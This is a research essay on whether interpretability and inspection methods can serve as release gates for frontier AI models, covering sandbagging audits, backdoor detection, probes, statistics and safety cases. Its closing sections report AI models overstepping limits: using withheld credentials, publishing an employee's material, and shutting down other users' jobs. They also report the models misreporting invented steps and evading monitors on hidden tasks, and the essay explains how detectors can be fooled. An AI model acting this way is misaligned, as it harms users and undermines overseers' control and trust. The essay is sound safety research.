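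The grading may also have favoured the new method slightly. The researchers judged that the earlier rubric gave too little credit for evidence from internals, so they added a clause to credit it. That was reasonable, but it makes comparisons with earlier results unreliable. The benchmark's only target is faulty, so it can't be used to measure a false alarm rate.

### Finding deliberate underperformance

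The UK AI Security Institute's exercise did include sound models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models and a blue team tried to work out which were sandbagging. The red team had trained two of them from Llama 3.3 70B to sandbag by imitating a much smaller Llama model unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. One of these, Cedar, underperformed on many tests, and the other, Oak, only on hacking challenges. The three sound models had features meant to mislead the blue team. One overused double negatives, one switched languages while reasoning, and one was the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing.

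In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It concluded that all three sound models were sandbagging and said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained them on one correct solution from a test and checked whether their scores jumped. Cedar's did, and the team raised its estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. It also cleared one of the sound models. But it lowered its estimate for Oak from 93% to 49%, having run out of time to try the training on hacking challenges. The team classified two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

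Internal access could have added more than these scores suggest. Across many tests, the probes gave Cedar high deception scores more consistently than they did any other model. The blue team had this evidence in the first phase but did not trust it, because the team could not tell whether the probes were detecting deception. It had some reason for doubt, since double negatives also set the probes off.

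After the exercise, the researchers found that training on one solution would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points. The same kind of training had raised a sound model's score on a science test by 10 points, so a higher score after training does not prove sandbagging. The training removed sandbagging in both faulty models, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it as a precaution even if they cannot tell whether a model was sandbagging.

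The blue team had done much better in an earlier trial with simpler models. In 40 person-hours, it identified one of the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. A developer would have been far too confident in its methods if it had tested them only on easy models like these.

### An automated auditor with different tools

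Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit their 56 models. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the target. Success rose to 58.0% when the target continued plain text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when the tool supplied the start of the target's answer.

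The white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training. On the models with the stronger concealment training, the tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse on average than chat alone.

For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and adding an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, raised it to 14. But two of the black-box tools reached 15. Inspection therefore appears to help a great deal when compared with chat alone, but not when compared with the best black-box tools.

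Part of the problem was how the auditor used its tools. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering the models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because they often admitted to faults they did not have and the auditor followed these false leads. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might use the same evidence better. A developer who uses an inspection method as a release gate therefore has to test the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the output.

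Results in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) also favoured black-box methods. The study covered 108 models trained on poisoned data, meaning data that someone had tampered with. For each model, the auditor had to pick out the affected task from 141 candidates. With the same prompts, a black-box method based on next-word probabilities placed the right task in its top three for 66 models, while two white-box methods based on internal states did so for 29 and 25. The white-box methods placed every affected task in the top three only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison, which the developer of a new frontier model may not have.

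### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A sophisticated method of reading internals can also perform worse than a simple one. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2, an open Google model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Some of the test prompts disguised harmful requests in new ways.

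An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. This score is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Those that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. The team had expected them to handle new prompts better than the probe, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

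Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the autoencoder discards relevant information.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of its features responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected such differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the autoencoder too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods could find such patterns about as well, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve detection.

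The DeepMind team then made research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda says the team had spent the first half of 2024 improving measures such as reconstruction quality without learning much. It now aims to check, about two weeks into a new line of research, whether the work has helped with some objective task. Nanda still considers sparse autoencoders good at suggesting explanations that researchers had not expected, but says probes and steering do better when researchers already know which concept they want. *AuditBench* only weakly supports the first claim, because its auditors did not know what to look for and sparse autoencoders still helped little overall.

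The usual quality scores are a poor substitute for such tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights often scored about as well as those trained on real models. The random networks had learned nothing, so a good score does not by itself show that a method has found concepts the model uses.

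### What ten models can show

Suppose that a method detects 8 of 10 planted flaws. Its detection rate looks like 80%, but ten models are too few to tell. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate is p and the ten results are independent, the probability of detecting at least 8 is

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The lower limit is the value of p that makes this probability 2.5%, which is about 44%. The upper limit is the value that makes the probability of detecting 8 or fewer equal to 2.5%:

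1 − p¹⁰ − 10p⁹(1 − p) = 0.025

This gives about 97%. The method might therefore catch nearly every flaw of this kind, or it might miss more than half of them. The same calculation gives these intervals for other results:

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 flaws detected | 44% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 flaws detected | 69% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 flaws detected | 71% to 87% |
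| 0 false alarms on 10 sound models | 0% to 31% |
| 0 false alarms on 72 sound models | 0% to 5% |

To show that a method's false alarm rate is below 5%, a developer would need to test it on at least 72 sound models without a single false alarm. None of the exercises with human auditors used close to that many models. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

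Small samples also make it hard to show that internal access helps. Suppose auditors find 6 of 10 flaws with behavioural tools, and the same 6 plus 2 more with white-box tools. If the white-box tools made no real difference, a flaw found with only one set of tools would be equally likely to be found with either. The chance that both extra flaws would be found with the white-box tools is then ½ × ½ = 25%, so the result is weak evidence. Even if auditors using white-box tools never missed a flaw that the behavioural tools had found, they would need at least six extra finds to reach the usual 5% significance level in a two-sided test.

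Running an automated auditor many times doesn't solve this problem. Sixteen runs on one model show how reliably the auditor finds that model's flaw, but they still test only one flaw. *AuditBench* includes hundreds of runs for each set of tools but only 14 kinds of behaviour, and every model in its main results comes from the same Llama model. Similarly, the three successful teams in Anthropic's 2025 exercise all found the same motive.

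### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Even a large sample supports conclusions only about flaws like those in it, and planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a flaw that developed over a long training run might be more spread out. An inspector could then do well in an exercise by noticing traces of the fine-tuning, so the UK institute's red team also fine-tuned some of the models without planted flaws.

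They may also be unusually hard to find. The red team trained its sandbagging models directly to give worse answers, so the models did not need to reason about sandbagging, and reading their chain of thought could not expose them. A model that developed its own reasons for sandbagging might write them down. But it might also resist the single-solution training that worked well on Cedar and Oak. The bias can therefore go in different directions for different methods, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the detection rate.

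How researchers plant a flaw affects the results. In *AuditBench*, average success across the tools was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger version. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of clinical models with planted biases. All three white-box methods helped auditors find racial bias, but steering lowered the recovery rate for age bias by 0.21. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that more often put their bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79.

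Developers can reduce this problem by planting each flaw in several ways and reporting the results separately. They can also use accidental faults whose cause they later confirmed. A good test case would be an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered in the wrong language because of mismatched training examples. But developers know only about the accidental faults they noticed, which may be easier to find than the unnoticed flaws that matter most for a release gate.

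### Carrying results over to a new model

Developers need these methods to work on their newest model, but most published results are about older or smaller ones. A probe's direction is specific to one model's activations, so a new model usually needs a new probe, and training it the same way may not work. The blue team's deception probes gave a clear signal on Cedar but failed on Oak, although both models came from the same version of Llama.

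Small choices can also determine whether a method works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to reward models when they trained their autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of Haiku 3.5. An autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way through revealed specific biases but no such references, so someone who had tried only that layer would have missed the motive.

The method also needs a suitable baseline. The blue team became more suspicious of one sound model because its probe scores were higher than those on a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set.

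Before relying on a method, a developer should therefore plant at least a few flaws in copies of the new model. The developer can also run an easier check, which is to instruct the model to underperform and test whether its deception scores rise. If they don't, that is a good reason not to use the probe. The blue team ran this check on each model and rightly disregarded the probe on Oak, whose scores did not rise. Passing the check does not prove that a probe would detect hidden sandbagging, because a model that follows an instruction to fail may represent the situation differently.

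### Training against the detector

A detector that passed all these tests can still stop working if the developer trains the model to satisfy it. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. They recommend validating internal indicators before treating them as safety metrics.

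The toy probe for test awareness, which gave the activation (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) a score of 0.28, shows how this could happen. If a developer penalises high scores during training, the model could lower its score by no longer representing the situation as a test. It could instead change the activation to (0.3, 0.9, 0.5), which scores −0.12, and carry the same information in the second neuron, which the probe ignores. Later layers could still use that information. Both changes satisfy the penalty equally well, so the developer cannot tell from the score which one occurred.

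Earlier research had shown that training can hide information from white-box detectors, so the UK institute did not let its red team train models against them. The results therefore apply only to detectors that developers keep out of training. Even without such training, the red team caused false alarms by using double negatives, which it guessed would confuse the probes.

A developer can make a detector less reliable even without training the model directly on its score. If the developer produces 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest deception score, it may have selected a model whose deception the detector misses. The same can happen if staff keep changing the training data until a warning disappears. The safest approach is to reserve at least one detector for the release check and withhold its scores from the people who train the model. Once they have used those scores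 to fix a problem, the developer needs a different detector or a new test of the old one.

### A minimum validation record

A reviewer deciding whether a method belongs in a release gate should ask to see at least the following:

- The question that the method answers, and the exact procedure, including the layer, the pooling rule, the cut-off and who interprets the output. The developer should have fixed these before the test.
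- The number of planted-flaw models, how the developer made them, and evidence that each one has its flaw and does not readily confess to it.
- The number of sound models, some of which should have harmless oddities and a similar amount of fine-tuning.
- Who ran the test, how much time and access they had, and how the organisers kept them from learning the answers.
- Detection and false alarm rates as raw counts with confidence intervals, separately for each kind of flaw. Repeated runs on one model should not count as separate models.
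- The results of the best available behavioural tools on the same models with the same time, and the flaws that only the internal method found.
- The results of a simple probe, where one can answer the question, and of controls such as random directions or a network with random weights.
- A test on the model up for release or a close relative of it, with an explanation of any differences between the two.
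- Every use of the detector, or of one like it, in training the model or choosing which version to release.
- Every flaw that the method missed and every sound model that it flagged, with the likely reason for each.

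## Setting thresholds and turning results into a decision

An inspection rule needs two thresholds. A capability threshold determines which models need inspection, and a decision threshold determines which results delay or stop a release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published capability thresholds, though a dispute over Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows that they can be hard to apply. Decision thresholds for inspection are less developed. How strict they should be depends on how likely a fault was before the inspection, how often the method is wrong, and how much worse it would be to release a faulty model than to delay a sound one.

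### Capability thresholds in company policies

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, for example, a High model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and a Critical model could help an expert develop a new, highly dangerous weapon. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

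The cybersecurity threshold comes closest to a trigger for inspection. Before OpenAI uses a model rated High on a large scale internally, it must have safeguards against misalignment as well as strong security. This is because a model with enough hacking skill and autonomy could get past sandboxes and monitoring, and OpenAI would then lose its means of tracking every other risk. Inspection could provide some of the evidence that such a model is unlikely to try to evade these controls.

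OpenAI also has a rule for sandbagging. If a model deliberately underperforms, testers must either find a way to bring out its real ability or assume a cautious upper limit for it. If an inspection found signs of deliberate error, that would be a good reason to apply this rule.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. One covers models that can help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new types. A third covers automated research. The fourth covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and it depends on how people use a model as well as what the model can do. A model meets it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is autonomous and devious enough that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that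 later has grave consequences.

This last threshold is the best basis for an inspection rule. The same model might fall below it as a public chatbot and above it as an agent with access to the company's training code, so the rule would apply from internal deployment onwards. Anthropic accepts that the case for safety at this threshold can at first rely on the model's limited abilities, but expects to need evidence about the model's propensities as the risk becomes harder to rule out. At the automated research threshold, the company's plans include doing its own alignment assessments that draw on interpretability, but they do not make release conditional on any particular finding.

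All these thresholds describe real-world effects, but testers can measure only proxies for them. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In its biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, teams of experts used the model to plan ambitious projects, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model was below the threshold for new weapons, but asked what score would have changed the company's mind. Anthropic had placed the previous model below the same threshold "with some uncertainty".

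thezvi's question matters less for an inspection trigger than for a decision to withhold a model, because an unnecessary inspection is a much smaller mistake. A developer can choose a test score well below the dangerous level, publish it in advance and inspect every model that exceeds it.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic considers its automated research threshold met in either of two cases. In one, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the other, AI progress undergoes "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

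- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the combined capabilities of its models to improve at twice the earlier rate.
- The earlier rate means both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

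Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

Doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, as Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of the policy. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR's estimate of the effect on overall progress was far smaller. Researchers disagree about how to convert one figure into the other. Anthropic once estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed. Redwood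 Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that a 40-fold speed-up in labour would far more than double the rate of progress. Productivity surveys are therefore a poor way to decide whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the survey was small and its questions were coarse. Later estimates relied more on the trend in benchmark scores:

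| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 times |
| METR's November study, which included unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Estimate for Claude Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 times (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

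In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that the company itself had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

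thezvi thought the threshold had been met already. When researchers refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the refits gave a rate of at least 2, so the data could not rule out a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought Anthropic had probably crossed the line, as quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The disagreement is partly about who has to prove what. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.62 to 2.28, so Anthropic cannot show at that level of confidence that progress has not doubled, and critics cannot show that it has. The policy's definition does not set a level of confidence.

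A developer could choose one by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that missing a real doubling would be r times as bad as taking precautions too early. If p is the probability that progress has doubled, the developer should act when

p > 1 / (1 + r)

The developer should act at any probability above 25% if r = 3, or above 50% if r = 1. If the share of refits, 32%, is a fair guide to the probability, that is enough to act in the first case but not the second. On a matter this serious, r is surely well above 1, so thezvi has the stronger argument about what Anthropic should do. But the share of refits is only a rough guide, because it leaves out uncertainty about the baseline and about which models to count. A single jump in ability fits the released models alone about as well as a lasting acceleration does, and becomes implausible only when the unreleased models are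 included.

Waiting for firmer evidence is also risky. Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. A threshold that includes expected progress avoids some of the delay, but outsiders then have to trust the forecast. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's study. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what was driving the acceleration could help other companies speed up too. McCandlish also promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

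An inspection rule can avoid most of this dispute by setting its trigger lower. If Anthropic had to inspect its models more thoroughly once progress reached 1.5 times the earlier rate, the whole interval for Mythos 5.2 would be above the trigger. The policy suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements. The trigger should apply to the strongest model in internal use. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released, so a rule that covered only released models could miss the model that speeds up research the most.

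### What a flag or a clean result means

Suppose a developer inspects a new model for a hidden objective, and that the chance of one was 2% before the inspection. In tests on models with planted flaws, the method detected 80% of the faulty models and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 such models, 200 would have a hidden objective, and the method would flag 160 of them. It would also flag 980 of the 9,800 sound models. The chance that a flagged model has a hidden objective is therefore

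160 / (160 + 980) = 14%

The method would pass 40 faulty models and 8,820 sound ones, so after a clean result the chance is

40 / (40 + 8,820) = 0.45%

A flag makes a hidden objective seven times as likely as before, yet about six out of seven flagged models are sound. The result depends heavily on both error rates:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance of a hidden objective after a flag | After a clean result |
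|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 14% | 0.45% |
| 30% | 10% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 1% | 62% | 0.41% |

If the method detects only 30% of faulty models, a clean result barely reduces the original 2% probability that the model is faulty. Lowering the false alarm rate makes a flag much more informative but hardly affects how informative a clean result is, which depends mainly on the share of faulty models the method misses.

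These differences can determine whether a model should be released. Suppose the developer judges that releasing a model with a hidden objective would be 100 times as bad as delaying a sound one. By the formula above, it should release the model only if the chance of a hidden objective is below 1/101, or about 1%. If the chance is 2%, the developer needs further evidence before release. A clean result from the method with an 80% detection rate would bring the chance below 1%, but one from the method with a 30% detection rate would not.

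The result depends on how accurate the estimates behind it are. If a method caught 8 of 10 planted flaws, its true detection rate might be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A clean result would then leave a chance of a flaw between 0.07% and 1.3%, which could be above or below the 1% threshold. The initial estimate of that chance matters even more. If it were 20%, a flag would raise it to 67% and a clean result would lower it only to 5.3%.

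Nobody has a well-founded figure for the initial chance, and Anthropic mostly uses phrases such as "very unlikely" in its risk reports. Such phrases avoid false precision, but they can hide disagreement, since one reader might take "unlikely" to mean 2% and another 14%. A developer could instead give a range of figures for the initial chance and report whether the decision would be the same across all of them.

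### What it means to find no cases

An inspector may also want to know how often a model does something wrong, such as deceiving a user on purpose. Suppose a detector scans 3,000 transcripts, people check every transcript it flags, and they confirm no cases. If the true rate is p and the detector never misses a case, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

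(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of transcripts. If the detector finds only half of the cases, a transcript produces a confirmed case at a rate of only p/2, and the limit doubles:

(1 − p/2)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.2%

For a product with 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.2% would mean 20,000 cases daily. That might be tolerable for minor dishonesty, but it would be far too high for attempts to disable security systems. With the same detector, showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 6 million transcripts without a confirmed case.

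The calculation also assumes that the transcripts are independent and resemble real use. Testers often run the same scenario many times, and repeated runs add less information than new scenarios would. If the 3,000 transcripts came from 100 scenarios, and the model always behaved the same way within a scenario, the effective sample would be 100 and the limit about 3%, even with a perfect detector. If the model recognised the scenarios as tests, the limit would apply only to its behaviour when it recognises a test. Replayed conversations like those Williams and colleagues used are a better sample for this calculation.

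### Pass marks, investigations and safety cases

A developer can compare an inspection result with a fixed pass mark, treat it as a reason to investigate further, or use it as part of a broader argument that the model is safe.

A fixed cut-off blocks the release of any model that scores above it. The rule is predictable, and managers under commercial pressure cannot easily argue around it. But with the error rates in the example, it would block about six sound models for every faulty one. Staff would soon stop taking it seriously, or would adjust their models until the score fell, which could make the detector useless. A higher cut-off might reduce the false alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 50%. A flag would then mean a 51% chance of a hidden objective, which is a strong reason to stop, but a clean result would still leave a 1% chance of one.

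The developer could instead hold the release and investigate every flag. In the example, 1,140 out of 10,000 models would go to a second stage. Suppose this stage uses a method that detects 70% of faulty models and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones, with errors independent of the first method's. If the second method also flags the model, the chance of a hidden objective rises from 14% to 85%. If it does not, the chance falls to 4.8%, which is still more than twice the original 2%. A clean second result therefore does not cancel the first flag, although people who want to release the model may be tempted to act as if it does.

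To prevent this, the developer should decide before the inspection which follow-up tests it will run, how long they may take and what result would end the hold. Staff would need to have the tests ready, because a review before internal use can leave little time. Anthropic has used a gate of only 24 hours.

In a safety case, inspection is one source of evidence among several. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February has a structure of this kind. Anthropic supported its conclusion that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low with four claims:

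1. Experience with earlier models and the way it trained this one gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
2. Its alignment assessment had not found any.
3. The model was not capable enough to undermine that assessment.
4. The model had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and limited ability to act as an agent.

Interpretability work was one of seven kinds of evidence for the third claim. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) expands the argument to eight claims. The report lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

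A safety case is well suited to evidence that is useful but too weak to decide a release by itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the "limited amount" of white-box investigation the company had done on recent models provided further reassurance. "Further reassurance" is a fair description of what these methods can support.

The weakness of this approach is that no inspection result ever has to change the conclusion. When Anthropic updated its argument for Mythos 5.2, it acknowledged that the model's greater abilities had weakened some of the supporting claims, but judged that the remaining evidence was more than enough. thezvi broadly accepted this, but worried that arguing from one release to the next could keep an old argument in use after it had stopped being convincing, because each small change would be easy to dismiss. In its policy,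 Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a strong argument, and suggests that third parties should ultimately judge whether such arguments are adequate.

With current methods, it is best to investigate every flag and use the result in a safety case that states in advance what would defeat each claim. For example, a developer whose claim relies on good behaviour in alignment tests could commit to withdrawing it if suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised the rate of serious misbehaviour above a stated limit. A fixed pass mark makes sense only when the question is narrow and the detector has a very low false alarm rate.

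### Tests that fail together

A safety case can look stronger than it is if its author multiplies error rates as though the tests were independent. Suppose two methods each detect 80% of faulty models and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, and that the chance of a hidden objective is again 2% at the start. The combined result depends on how far their errors overlap:

| How the methods' errors are related | Chance of a hidden objective if both are clean | If both flag the model |
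|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.10% | 57% |
| Partly shared | 0.36% | 23% |
| Always the same | 0.45% | 14% |

In the middle row, the second method misses three-quarters of the faulty models that the first misses, and wrongly flags half of the sound models that the first wrongly flags. Treating the methods as independent would understate the risk remaining after two clean results by more than a factor of three, and would make two flags look far more serious than they are.

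Inspection methods can fail together for many reasons. A probe and a natural language autoencoder may read the same layer, so both would miss a plan that the model represents elsewhere. Two detectors may have been trained on the same invented examples of deception, or rely on the same AI model to grade their output. Behavioural tests and probes can also fail together if both use scenarios that the model recognises as artificial.

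The same problem can affect a whole safety case. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt sabotage and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It described its sources of evidence as "often independent", but both assessments relied partly on tests of the model's ability to act covertly. If those tests underestimated that ability, Anthropic would have been too confident both that it had seen the model's real tendencies and that its monitors would catch an attempt. If each assessment gave a probability of 1%, multiplying them would give one in 10,000, but underestimating the model's covert ability could make the true figure much higher.

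Developers can partly measure how much the methods' misses overlap by running every method on the same models with planted flaws and counting the flaws that all of them miss. Until they have enough models for a precise count, they should give the most credit to a second method that differs from the first in its data, its scenarios and the part of the model it examines. When in doubt, they should use the miss rate of the best single method instead of multiplying the methods' miss rates together.

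### When behavioural and internal evidence conflict

Evaluations can produce conflicting evidence, as they did for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security. Taken alone, this is a large improvement, but the model's outputs and internals both showed frequent signs of test awareness.

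Such evidence can mean two different things. A sign of test awareness weakens a good test result but does not show that the model has a fault. A sign of deliberate deception is evidence of a fault in itself. The right response therefore depends on what the inspectors found as well as on how strong the signal was. A developer could use the following rules:

| Behavioural tests | Inspection | Action |
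|---|---|---|
| Good | Clean, from a validated method | Release with normal monitoring, and state the remaining risk. |
| Good | Signs of test awareness | Discount the affected tests. Repeat them in more realistic settings and with the awareness suppressed before relying on them. |
| Good | Signs of deception or a hidden objective | Hold the release and limit internal access. Investigate with a method that is likely to make different errors. |
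| Bad | Clean | Treat the bad behaviour as real. Correct it and test again. |
| Bad | Signs of deception or a hidden objective | Stop the release, restrict internal use and look for the cause in training. Use a fresh detector after any retraining. |
| Good | No validated method available | Treat the inspection as missing, not clean. Rely on other evidence and limit what the model can reach. |

The table is deliberately asymmetric. A clean inspection never offsets bad behaviour, because a model's actions can harm people whatever its activations contain. But an inspection flag can delay the release of a model that behaves well, because a deceptive model might behave well too. As a result, the release of some sound models will be delayed by investigations they did not need.

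Someone still has to be able to override the rules, since a detector can malfunction or a delay can itself do harm, for example when a new model is needed to fix security flaws. At OpenAI, company leaders hold this power, under the board committee's oversight. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy gives its chief science officer, chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto major advances in capability. It adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so these powers depend largely on trust.

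An inspection rule should make it easier to impose a hold than to lift one. Any member of the inspection team should be able to impose it. A safety lead who does not answer to the product or training teams could lift it once the planned follow-up tests are complete and meet the standard set in advance. If the tests leave the flag unexplained, only the chief executive and the board's safety committee together should be able to approve the release. They should record their reasons, their estimate of the remaining risk and any limits on the model's use. Their approval should cover one version of the model and one stage of deployment, so that an exception for employees does not become permission for a public release.

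No one should be able to clear a model by moving the cut-off after seeing its score. An AI model's approval also should not be enough to lift a hold. Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August risk report. Such a review may help find mistakes, but Claude models were also the subject of the report. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence at the automated research threshold, because by then AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments and could manipulate it.

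## What inspection found and missed in actual releases

The fullest public record of internal inspection around a release covers four Claude Mythos models that Anthropic released between April and November 2026. Inspectors found signs of concealment and test awareness that the models had not stated. These findings changed how Anthropic described the risk, and sometimes how it trained the models. But Anthropic cited behavioural tests and failures in real use as its reasons for restricting a model or raising its risk rating.

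### The 24-hour gate for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let employees work with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, so an early version could act inside the company's systems before anyone had assessed its alignment in depth. Claude Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic added a 24-hour restriction on internal use in February 2026. During that time, only a small testing group could use the first deployable version, and employees could not run it in agentic tools such as Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

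Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including:

- an enlarged automated audit, and a version of it with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed by steering
- tests of the model's ability to evade safeguards, and checks for sandbagging
- a measurement of how much the model could work out without writing any reasoning
- a replay of a week of real prompts from employees' coding agents
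- a review of the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys.

Only the steered audit clearly involved the model's internals, so this was mostly a behavioural gate.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, but it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes invented steps it had not carried out or submitted proofs it knew were wrong. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and employees got access on 24 February.

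### What the gate missed

The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while employees were using early versions under monitoring. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents. One version published an employee's internal technical material on GitHub against that person's wishes. Another, asked to stop a single evaluation job, shut down every user's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. In several cases, the model searched a computer's memory for credentials that Anthropic had withheld, and found some.

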